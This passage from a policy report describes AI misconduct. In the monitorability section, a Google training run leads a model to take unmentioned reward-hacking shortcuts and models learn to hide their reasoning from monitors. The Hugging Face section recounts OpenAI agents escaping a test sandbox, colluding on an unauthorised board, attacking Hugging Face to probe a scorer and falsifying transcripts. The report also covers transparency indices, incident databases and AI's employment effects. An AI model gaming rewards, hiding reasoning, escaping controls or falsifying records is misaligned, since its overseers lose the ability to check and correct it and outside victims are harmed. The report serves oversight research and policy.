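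Fewer tasks now meet that condition. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's measurements of how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report on the paper, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that earlier models could solve would take the student about 6 minutes. Mathematics may be a poor guide to other kinds of thinking, such as planning a fraud.

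AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models omit content from their reasoning unprompted in real use.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

In October 2026 Google described a case in which a model's written reasoning looked better while its behaviour got worse. During training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks, and it may learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the work. For example, a model that has to make a program pass its tests might edit the tests. Developers call this reward hacking and often penalise it. In one of Google's training runs, the penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too, so the model could lose its reward by writing about a shortcut.

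*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run, which was small and not part of any model that Google released. During the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Over the same period, open talk of shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

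If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them, the model would have taken 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, from 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen by only about 10%, from 89 to 80. The 61% fall in vocabulary was larger than the decline in openness, probably because the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it did mention.

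In a comparable run at Google, from after the company removed the visibility of the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less, but not that it made the model take more of them, since models can discover more shortcuts as training continues. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had already produced the same silence about shortcuts on purpose in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*.

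This is an example of Goodhart's law, because the amount of suspicious language stopped being a good sign of misconduct once training put pressure on it. Google noticed the silent shortcuts because it could examine the solutions as well as the reasoning. An official who hears that a model rarely writes about cheating should therefore ask for a separate count of cheating based on what the model did, and ask whether any part of training rewarded or penalised the reasoning.

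Developers can also miss a weakness because nobody has designed a test for it. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any other current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for that ability didn't exist yet.

### Monitorability

Monitorability is a more modest goal than a full explanation. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. For example, a bank can block an AI agent's unauthorised payment before anyone understands what led to it.

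It is also easier to score. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI multiply the share of bad cases that a monitor flags by the share of good cases that it lets through. A monitor that flags 80% of the bad cases and lets through 95% of the good ones scores 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

The score measures a model and a monitor together, so a better monitor can raise it even if the model hasn't changed. It also doesn't depend on how common misconduct is. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 100 of a million tasks. The monitor with a score of 0.76 would catch 80 of those 100 cases and raise about 50,000 false alarms. A public body therefore needs to know both the score and how many alarms its staff can check.

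Monitors usually look at what an agent does, what it writes in its reasoning, or both. The reasoning matters most when the actions look normal. A transfer to a new supplier may be routine or part of a fraud, and the difference may appear only in the agent's plan. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues had described reading the reasoning as promising but imperfect, and warned that developers' own design decisions might make it impossible.

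AISI took up this concern in May 2026 in *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. The paper draws on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, academia and non-profit organisations. It covers audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident, and concludes that the foundations of all three are likely to erode without intervention. Interviews are a sensible way to find out what might go wrong, but they can't show whether it is already happening.

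AISI then began to track the relevant properties in its tests of unreleased models. In December it reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than it had expected. Developers have reported similar findings. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

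Developers can probably slow any decline in how easily models can be monitored, but this takes more computing power. Guan and colleagues found that models were generally easier to monitor when they wrote longer reasoning. A smaller model that reasoned at length could perform as well as a larger one that reasoned briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computing power overall. A government that buys an agent for sensitive work could ask for this option and pay for the extra computing.

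### Two laboratories lower their aims

When written reasoning becomes less informative, the obvious alternative is to look inside the model. For years Anthropic's interpretability team tried to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. On 3 December 2026 it announced that it had shifted its focus to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

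Lindsey gives several reasons to focus on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. These tools are improving, while a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The tools are also more urgent because models are becoming harder to monitor. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

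Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that their team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. A talk on the same change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, recommends tasks that can be tested on current models and that stand in for important safety problems.

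Policymakers should therefore expect the leading laboratories to produce results on particular tasks, such as how often a tool finds a planted flaw, rather than a figure for how much of a model they understand. These results are more useful than a vague claim of understanding, but a tool that finds known kinds of misconduct can't be used to rule out others. Teams that work to an 18-month horizon may also neglect the slower research needed to do that.

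### Scoring disclosure

Disclosure is much easier to score than interpretability because anyone can check whether a company has published something. The best-known score is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023. They assess each developer on 100 yes-or-no indicators and add up the points. The indicators cover what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and its distribution and use.

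The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored 13 companies. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people used their models, and the effects of that use. Wan and colleagues concluded that transparency had declined, but the 18-point fall is partly due to their changing some of the indicators and adding companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

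Weighting every indicator equally makes the total score simple to calculate but harder to use, because a company gains as many points for disclosing a minor fact about distribution as for disclosing an important one about training data. A minister worried about one subject will learn more from the indicators for that subject than from the total.

IBM's disclosure score of 95 doesn't mean that anyone can explain its models' answers. Anthropic scored 46, although its researchers have published some of the most detailed studies of what happens inside a model. DeepSeek scored 32, but it releases open-weight models, so any researcher with enough computing power can examine their internals. Any set of indicators should report understanding and disclosure separately, because averaging them would hide these differences.

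Legislation can improve a company's disclosure score as early as next year, for example by requiring the company to publish its energy use, but can't make the company understand a model that nobody yet knows how to explain. A regulator could still require the company to publish its interpretability test results, including failures.

### What companies leave out about social impact

The transparency index treats risk evaluations only in broad terms. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what developers and outsiders report about seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of the people who prepare data and moderate content. The study draws on 186 reports that developers issued when releasing models, 248 sources published after release (211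 of them entirely from third parties), and interviews with developers.

The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously, but they can study only what they can observe. They can compare a chatbot's answers in English and Swahili, for example, but they need the company to give an authoritative account of what it paid its content moderators or where its training data came from. In the interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped to sell the product or satisfied a legal requirement.

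The method partly explains the contrast in rigour. Reuel and colleagues included third-party papers only if they had passed peer review, but set no such requirement for company reports. Outsiders can also keep studying a popular model for years after its release report is published. Some of the researchers disclosed that they had worked on models or evaluations in the study, and the team applied the same rules to all of them. None of this affects the finding about wages, data sources and costs, which outsiders can't report if a company doesn't disclose them.

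Customers commonly rely on published results because running their own tests is expensive, so gaps in these reports leave them without information they need. Even complete reports would leave out much of what a minister wants to know. The study covered properties of the models themselves, not effects on employment, trust or inequality, which depend on how people use the models.

### Promised audits

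Disclosure scores also depend on companies reporting truthfully. An auditor with access to internal records could check the published figures. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire outside auditors under the White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that they have until 31 December to do so and to form internal safety teams. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, after the deadline for hiring auditors.

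How much the audits reveal will depend on their scope. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists subjects for a company's own auditors that would also suit outside ones. Auditors could examine the model (for instance, whether its safety tests are valid), the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), or governance (such as whether the board can stop a release). An auditor might find the paperwork and chain of command in order yet learn nothing about why the model behaves as it does.

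An auditor's access matters as much as the audit's scope. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, expects more capable models to get better at hiding that they have recognised a test. An auditor who can only converse with such a model may see nothing wrong. Access to its internals and training records would help, but companies will worry about leaking valuable secrets, so auditors may have to work on company premises under confidentiality rules.

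The government could also test the auditors. Before an audit, a company or a public institute could give them ten models, some with planted flaws, and publish how many flaws they found and how many sound models they wrongly flagged. Ten models would give only a rough estimate of an auditor's accuracy, and auditors would prepare for familiar kinds of flaw, so the company or institute would have to invent new kinds each year.

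## Incident reports

Incident reports start from something that went wrong in real use, so they can reveal problems that laboratory tests and audits miss because nobody thought to look for them. The number of incidents depends on who was looking and what they decided to count, as well as on how much harm occurred, though politicians and journalists often quote it as a measure of harm alone.

### How an event becomes an entry

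An incident gets counted only if someone notices the harm, suspects that an AI system contributed to it, and reports it to someone who keeps a list. An editor or a program then decides whether the event qualifies, whether it is already on the list, and how to classify it. Cases drop out along the way. For example, if people notice 60% of the harms of a certain kind, suspect AI in half of those, and report a quarter of the ones they suspect, at most 7.5% of the harms (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.25) reach the list.

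Incident reports miss some kinds of harm more often than others. People who see a faked video of a politician may well suspect AI, but an applicant rejected by screening software may never learn that a program made the decision. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents. Deepfakes are common, but their share of reports may also be high because journalists can easily find them and show them to readers.

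### Two lists built from the news

The AI Incident Database collects media reports that anyone can submit, and its editors turn them into numbered incidents. By the end of July 2026, the numbering had reached 1618. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 additions between May and July. The previous roundup ended at number 1361 in January, so the database added 109 incidents between February and April. Additions therefore rose 36% from one quarter to the next.

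Some of the rise came from one editor, Atherton, who noticed reports of faked videos around Kosovo's election, looked more closely at the local press and then worked backwards in time. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, and without them the rise would have been about 22%. Many of the additions are also old. Only 41 of the first 122 in the list are dated May, June or July 2026, and one is a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs, but the search did preserve cases that the international press had largely ignored.

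The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to read and classify news. In early December 2026 it listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, roughly twelve times as many as the AI Incident Database had in July. Much of the gap probably comes from what the software counts as an incident or hazard. Of the nine entries dated 2 December, three were classified as incidents and six as hazards. One hazard was Elon Musk warning in interviews that AI could cause human extinction, and another was the Greek prime minister telling students about deepfakes.

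In most industries a near miss is an event that almost did harm. The monitor records some of these, such as an AI-driven cyberattack on two Greek ministries that defenders stopped, but it counts them together with speeches, so the total is a poor measure of safety. The incident count is also mixed, because the software treats some accusations as harm. One of the three incidents from 2 December was a new lawsuit in which a Dutch company accuses OpenAI of copying its product database.

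Neither total reflects how serious the events were. The AI Incident Database has one entry for a system that skipped graduates' names at an Arizona college ceremony and one for Google's earthquake alert system, which reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people in 2023.

### Why a rising count is ambiguous

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

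Suppose people use a product 10 million times in a year, it does harm once in 10,000 uses, and the press reports 10% of the cases. The database gains 100 incidents. The next year, use doubles, harm falls to once in 20,000 uses, and journalists take more interest and report 15% of the cases. The database now gains 150 incidents, although the number of people harmed is still 1,000 and the risk per use has halved.

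The real figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. Booth (2026) reports growth of 50% a year between 2022 and 2024. If there were about 100 incidents in 2022, there were about 150 in 2023, and the number grew by a factor of 2.4 from 2023 to 2025. Over the same two years, the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% to 20.2%, according to the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* That is a factor of 2.3, so the number of incidents per firm using AI hardly changed.

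This is a crude rate, because the share of firms using AI doesn't show how much each firm uses it, and many of the incidents are scams and fake pictures made by people outside these firms. The yearly counts can also change, because the database keeps adding incidents to past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). A better rate would match each harm to its own kind of use, such as robotaxi collisions per million miles driven.

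The OECD notes that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. Using this share corrects for growth in press coverage, but not for growth in the use of AI. If newspapers publish twice as many articles about AI companies' share prices, the share of news about incidents falls even if no one is safer.

### Estimating what the lists miss

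A method called capture-recapture can estimate the total number of incidents from two lists of them. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake without catching them all. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one list has 200 incidents and another has 150, and 60 are on both. The first list contains 40% of the incidents on the second (60/150). If the lists are independent, it should also contain about 40% of all incidents, so the total is 200/0.4, or 500. In general:

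estimated total = (incidents on list A × incidents on list B) / incidents on both

Together the lists contain 290 different incidents (200 + 150 − 60), so an estimated 210 are missing from both. Chance alone gives the estimated total of 500 a 95% range of about 420 to 580.

Dependence between the lists can cause larger errors. If both rely on the same newspapers, famous incidents will tend to appear on both lists and obscure ones on neither, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. For example, if there are 1,000 incidents and the press never covers half of them, two lists drawn independently from the other half would give an estimate of 500. If the lists instead use different sources, such as the English-language press for one and everything else for the other, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. An overlap of 30 instead of 60 would double the estimate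 to 1,000.

The analyst also has to match incidents accurately across the two lists. If they miss 20 of the 60 shared incidents because the lists describe them differently, the estimate rises to 750.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both depend on the press, so an estimate from their overlap would probably be too low, even after an analyst removed the speeches and warnings. A list from a source other than the press would help more. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments collect AI incidents from sector regulators and consider an ombudsman to whom citizens could report harm. These lists would include some cases that never made the news, but they would need enough detail for an analyst to tell whether two entries describe the same event.

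### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had detected and stopped the intrusion, but nobody had yet connected it to OpenAI. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It said so publicly on 21 July.

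OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards and put them in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. At first OpenAI thought the agents had been looking for the test's answers, and early press coverage repeated this.

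METR, the independent evaluator, came to a different conclusion. OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They soon worked out how to produce the required answers without solving the tasks, but thought the automatic scorer would check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR understands that OpenAI had never built such a check.

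The investigation also reported how many agents were involved. OpenAI launched tens of thousands, about 1,200 of them found an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. That is a small percentage of all the agents but 58% of those on the board. The 58% is more worrying for anyone who plans to run large numbers of agents together, although agents with impossible tasks were more likely to look for help in the first place.

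METR had so much material that it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and it describes these agents as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR says the company removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond the redactions disclosed in the text. The investigation's greatest limit was that it did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, and according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the company had detected irregular activity as early as May.

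All of this counts as one incident in a database. Anyone who classified it from the July news would probably have recorded the wrong motive. The count also leaves out that the victim noticed the attack first, and that OpenAI took about a week to discover its own part in it. A regulator could record who detected each incident and how long the developer took to notice. A shrinking delay would be better evidence of improving oversight than a falling number of incidents.

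Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. A chart of such incidents would show a jump in the summer of 2026, but some of it is probably due to companies and journalists looking for and reporting cases they would otherwise have missed or kept quiet about.

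### What the law makes companies report

OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, had been in force since 1 January, but a state official told a legislative hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, except in a test designed to elicit that behaviour. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

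Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion for tests more narrowly than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which treats it as decisive. Their reading seems right, since OpenAI was testing hacking ability and not whether its models would deceive it. Arnold and Llerena think the condition about catastrophic risk was harder to meet. They also argue that a company often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or what its behaviour implies about future risk, until someone has investigated. For example, the METR report's evidence that agents had falsified their transcripts strengthens the case for deception, but METR published it more than two weeks after the hearing.

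Arnold and Llerena think companies should have to report events that are likely to change what the government or the public knows about the risks, such as an unexpected capability or a security failure, even if nobody is harmed. Companies could send a short notice first and the details later. Arnold and Llerena also warn against basing this duty only on a company's own risk assessments, because the company could then avoid reporting by assessing less.

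The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. That duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. A code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, gives them two days to send a first report about serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. As written, the cybersecurity category fits the Hugging Face break-in better than anything in SB 53. But the Act exempts some research and testing done before a product reaches the market, and that exemption may cover a company's internal experiments. Article 73 of the Act sets separate rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software.

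| | Who reports | What qualifies | Deadline | Public count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, mostly from press reports | Harm or near harm involving AI | None | Numbered to 1618 (July 2026) |
| OECD monitor | Software that reads the news | Harm, or plausible future harm | None | About 19,565 (December 2026) |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers; the public may also report | Death, injury, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | First summary due in 2027 |
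| EU code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious harm, disruption or security breach | 2 to 15 days | None required |

Reports required by law can include events that no journalist hears about, but outsiders learn little from them. California's SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests (LegiScan, *CA SB53*). The governor and legislators can receive them, possibly with redactions (CalMatters, 2025). The state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, once a year from 2027, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Researchers won't be able to match incidents in these summaries with those on other lists, as capture-recapture requires.

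Companies may also fail to report. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, according to McGuireWoods. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies the law targets, which earn at least $500 million a year. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. A low count in the first summary could therefore mean that little went wrong, that the definition excluded most events, or that companies failed to report them.

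In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues present SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and they want California to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting and to let officials order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, but these are not yet law. OpenAI, which had opposed an earlier and stricter bill, now also wants SB 53 strengthened.

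### Learning from near misses

Incident reports can cover near misses as well as accidents. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Hospitals in many countries also ask staff to record errors they caught in time. Stein and colleagues cite evidence that reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions.

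An incident-reporting scheme would collect events like OpenAI's early warnings in May. The company has conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Other developers might have checked their own test environments if they had heard about them. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log misbehaviour by agents systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

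The comparison with aviation is limited because a pilot usually recognises a near miss, whereas an AI company may have to search thousands of long transcripts to find one. A developer that runs millions of tests could also overwhelm a regulator with trivial reports, so regular summaries may work better than individual reports for all but the most serious cases. The company that reports the most near misses may simply be the one that searches most thoroughly, so officials shouldn't rank companies by this number.

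### Harms that never become incidents

An incident report needs a date and usually someone who can say what happened to them, and many of the effects that worry researchers have neither. A doctor who gradually loses the ability to read scans unaided can't name the day it happened, and when a company doesn't advertise a junior post, there is no rejected applicant to complain. A user's confidence in their own judgement, or the trust between people in a town, can also decline too slowly for anyone to report an incident.

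Of the 148 incidents the AI Incident Database added between May and July, only five fell under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms, compared with 27 for scams and impersonation. The five include allegations that hiring software secretly scored applicants and that pricing software helped petrol stations coordinate prices. These cases involve a named company and a specific accusation, which a general decline in hiring lacks.

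A diffuse harm can enter an incident database as a single lawsuit. On 1 December the OECD's monitor recorded an incident in which parents from eight US states sued Google, alleging that its AI tools in schools erode pupils' critical thinking. The monitor counts this once, on the day the case made the news, whether the allegation is false or the tools have harmed a great many children over a long time.

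## National statistics, surveys and trials of AI's effects on people

A harm that builds up too slowly to cause an incident can still appear in population statistics. Economists can count the young people in office jobs, pollsters can ask teenagers whether they feel lonely, and doctors can run trials. To conclude that AI caused a change, they each need to estimate what would have happened without AI. Much of the dispute about AI and jobs arises because economists make that estimate differently.

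### Young workers on American payrolls

The best-known evidence that AI reduces entry-level hiring is "Canaries in the Coal Mine", a study that three Stanford economists first released in August 2025. They use records from the payroll company ADP and sort occupations by exposure to AI. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) summarises the latest revision. In June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed ones. The shortfall was 15% in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, rather than dismissing more.

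Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. The 19% figure is the relative gap between the two groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), so nearly half of it comes from growth in the comparison group. If some graduates who couldn't find office work took jobs in care homes instead, they widen the gap twice, as missing office workers and as extra care workers.

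Comparing young people with other young people removes the effect of anything that hits the whole age group, such as a general slowdown in hiring. It doesn't remove the effect of a shock that hits exposed occupations harder, and critics have suggested that the rise in interest rates was such a shock. The Stanford team replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), a note arguing that exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing, but AI can do little of the work. The estimates of sensitivity cover workers of all ages, so they may not hold for the young. The gap also remains when the team leaves out technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

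In the same note, the team reported that when they controlled for changes in each firm's total employment, the decline became significant only in 2024, so other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. By August, they had also found that the gap shrinks when they account for education and that it is larger among ADP's clients than in national surveys. The estimates with firm controls had also become more sensitive to the choice of method. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

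Their best evidence that AI played a part is the pattern of losses across occupations. Young people's employment fell in occupations where AI usually automates tasks, but was flat or rising where AI mostly assists workers. It also fell in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks, which AI can learn from text. Higher interest rates wouldn't obviously produce this pattern. But occupations that rely on codified knowledge also tend to hire graduates, so a generally weak job market for graduates might produce some of it.

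### The missing 1.5 million

A second estimate compares US white-collar employment with its 2005–19 path. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports the calculation, which was made by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, and would have about 33.4 million if employment had stayed on that path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

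The size of the shortfall depends on where the old trend would have led. Growth only 0.7 percentage points a year slower than the trend would produce the whole shortfall over the roughly seven years since 2019. Slower population growth could explain some of that. The report's researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The shortfall is therefore a poor measure of AI's effect, although it is a good measure of how far white-collar employment has departed from its past trend.

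In the same report, the entry-level share of job advertisements in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, but it hardly changed across the broader economy. This comparison is more informative because a national slowdown would have affected both, although the industries that took up AI may also have been the ones that hired too many juniors in 2021.

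Researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab compare how fast the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT's release with how fast it changed during earlier technological shifts, such as the arrival of personal computers. They found little sign of a measurable effect on the workforce's composition, according to Workplace Insight's *Yale study finds little evidence that AI is taking people’s jobs*. NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* reports that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed largely steady, and that exposure wasn't rising among the unemployed. Those results date from October 2025, but Goodger and Wierzbicka still cited the lab's tracking a year later when they wrote that aggregate data don't yet reflect immediate job displacement.

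The Yale and Stanford results conflict less than they appear to. Suppose that people aged 22 to 25 hold 6% of exposed jobs. A 19% shortfall among them would then lower total employment in those jobs by only about 1.1%, which is hard to see in a national survey. The test on the unemployed also misses graduates who have never had a job, because they have no previous occupation to classify. Even if AI is changing the mix of jobs no faster than computers did, its effect may be large, since computers transformed office work.

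### Two Danish studies that disagree

The American studies infer AI's influence from the kind of work people do, but Danish researchers can see which workers and employers use it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) draws on a late 2024 survey answered by 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations. The national statistics office linked their answers to monthly records of pay and hours.

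Difference-in-differences compares how much two groups changed rather than their levels. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than similar non-users whose employers did not. But the records show that they already earned this premium before chatbots existed. After subtracting it, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out average effects above 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for those who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day.

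They also compared workplaces that encourage chatbot use with those that don't. Early-career employment has fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark too, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encourage chatbots. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, encouraging chatbot use could have reduced young workers' share of jobs there by at most a third of a percentage point. About 43% of workplaces encourage it, so they could explain at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of a national decline of about 0.6 points.

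In *Prompting Change*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), three economists at Denmark's central bank, reached a different result with similar records. They used a survey of about 4,000 firms to compare those that first adopted AI in 2023 with firms of similar size in the same industry that never did. Two years later, employment at the adopters was about 8% below its earlier trend, or about 14% below under one alternative weighting. The shortfall was concentrated among workers under 30 and came from reduced hiring. Average wages at these firms didn't change.

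The results probably differ partly because the teams measured adoption differently. Bonin and colleagues relied on firms' own reports of using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether their employer encouraged chatbots, but many people use chatbots without encouragement, which weakens the contrast between workplaces that encourage them and those that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard's records also stop in December 2024, while the central bank's panel runs into 2025.

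The central bank's estimate, by Bonin and colleagues, also relies on an assumption about growth, that each firm would have stayed on its pre-2023 trend without AI. A firm that expanded unusually fast after the pandemic and then returned to a normal pace would appear to have lost jobs to AI. Adopters and non-adopters looked alike before 2023, but only after the researchers had removed each firm's trend, so the similarity is weaker support for the estimate than it seems.

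A correct estimate of AI's effect on employment at firms can still mislead about employment across the country. For example, two firms might have 100 employees each. If the first adopts AI and hires four fewer people, and the second hires those four instead, the firms will have 96 and 104 employees, a gap of about 8%, although nobody is out of work. Bonin and colleagues found no visible effect on total employment, and suggest that workers whom adopters don't hire find jobs elsewhere.

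The error can also go the other way. If every firm stops hiring junior accountants because managers expect AI to do the work soon, adopters and non-adopters shrink together, and comparing them shows no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard call this the "missing intercept". They think it is small, partly because exposed occupations kept a stable 20% share of total hours and earnings and partly because 99.5% of non-users said AI hadn't affected their pay. The survey answers are weak evidence about hiring, since everyone surveyed already had a job in one of these occupations.

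Researchers can also address the differences between adopters and non-adopters by predicting adoption from something outside the firm. In a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues used the adoption rates of similar American firms to predict how far European firms would take up AI. They found that AI raised labour productivity by 4% at the firms that adopted it, without reducing employment there. This method prevents a European firm's own troubles from distorting the result, but a boom or slump that affects the same kind of firm on both continents could still distort it.

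| Evidence | Group studied | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Americans aged 22–25 in highly exposed jobs | Same age group in less exposed jobs | 19% shortfall |
| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US | American white-collar jobs | Their 2005–19 trend | 1.5 million fewer |
| Yale Budget Lab | Mix of American occupations since 2022 | Earlier technological shifts | Little sign of an effect |
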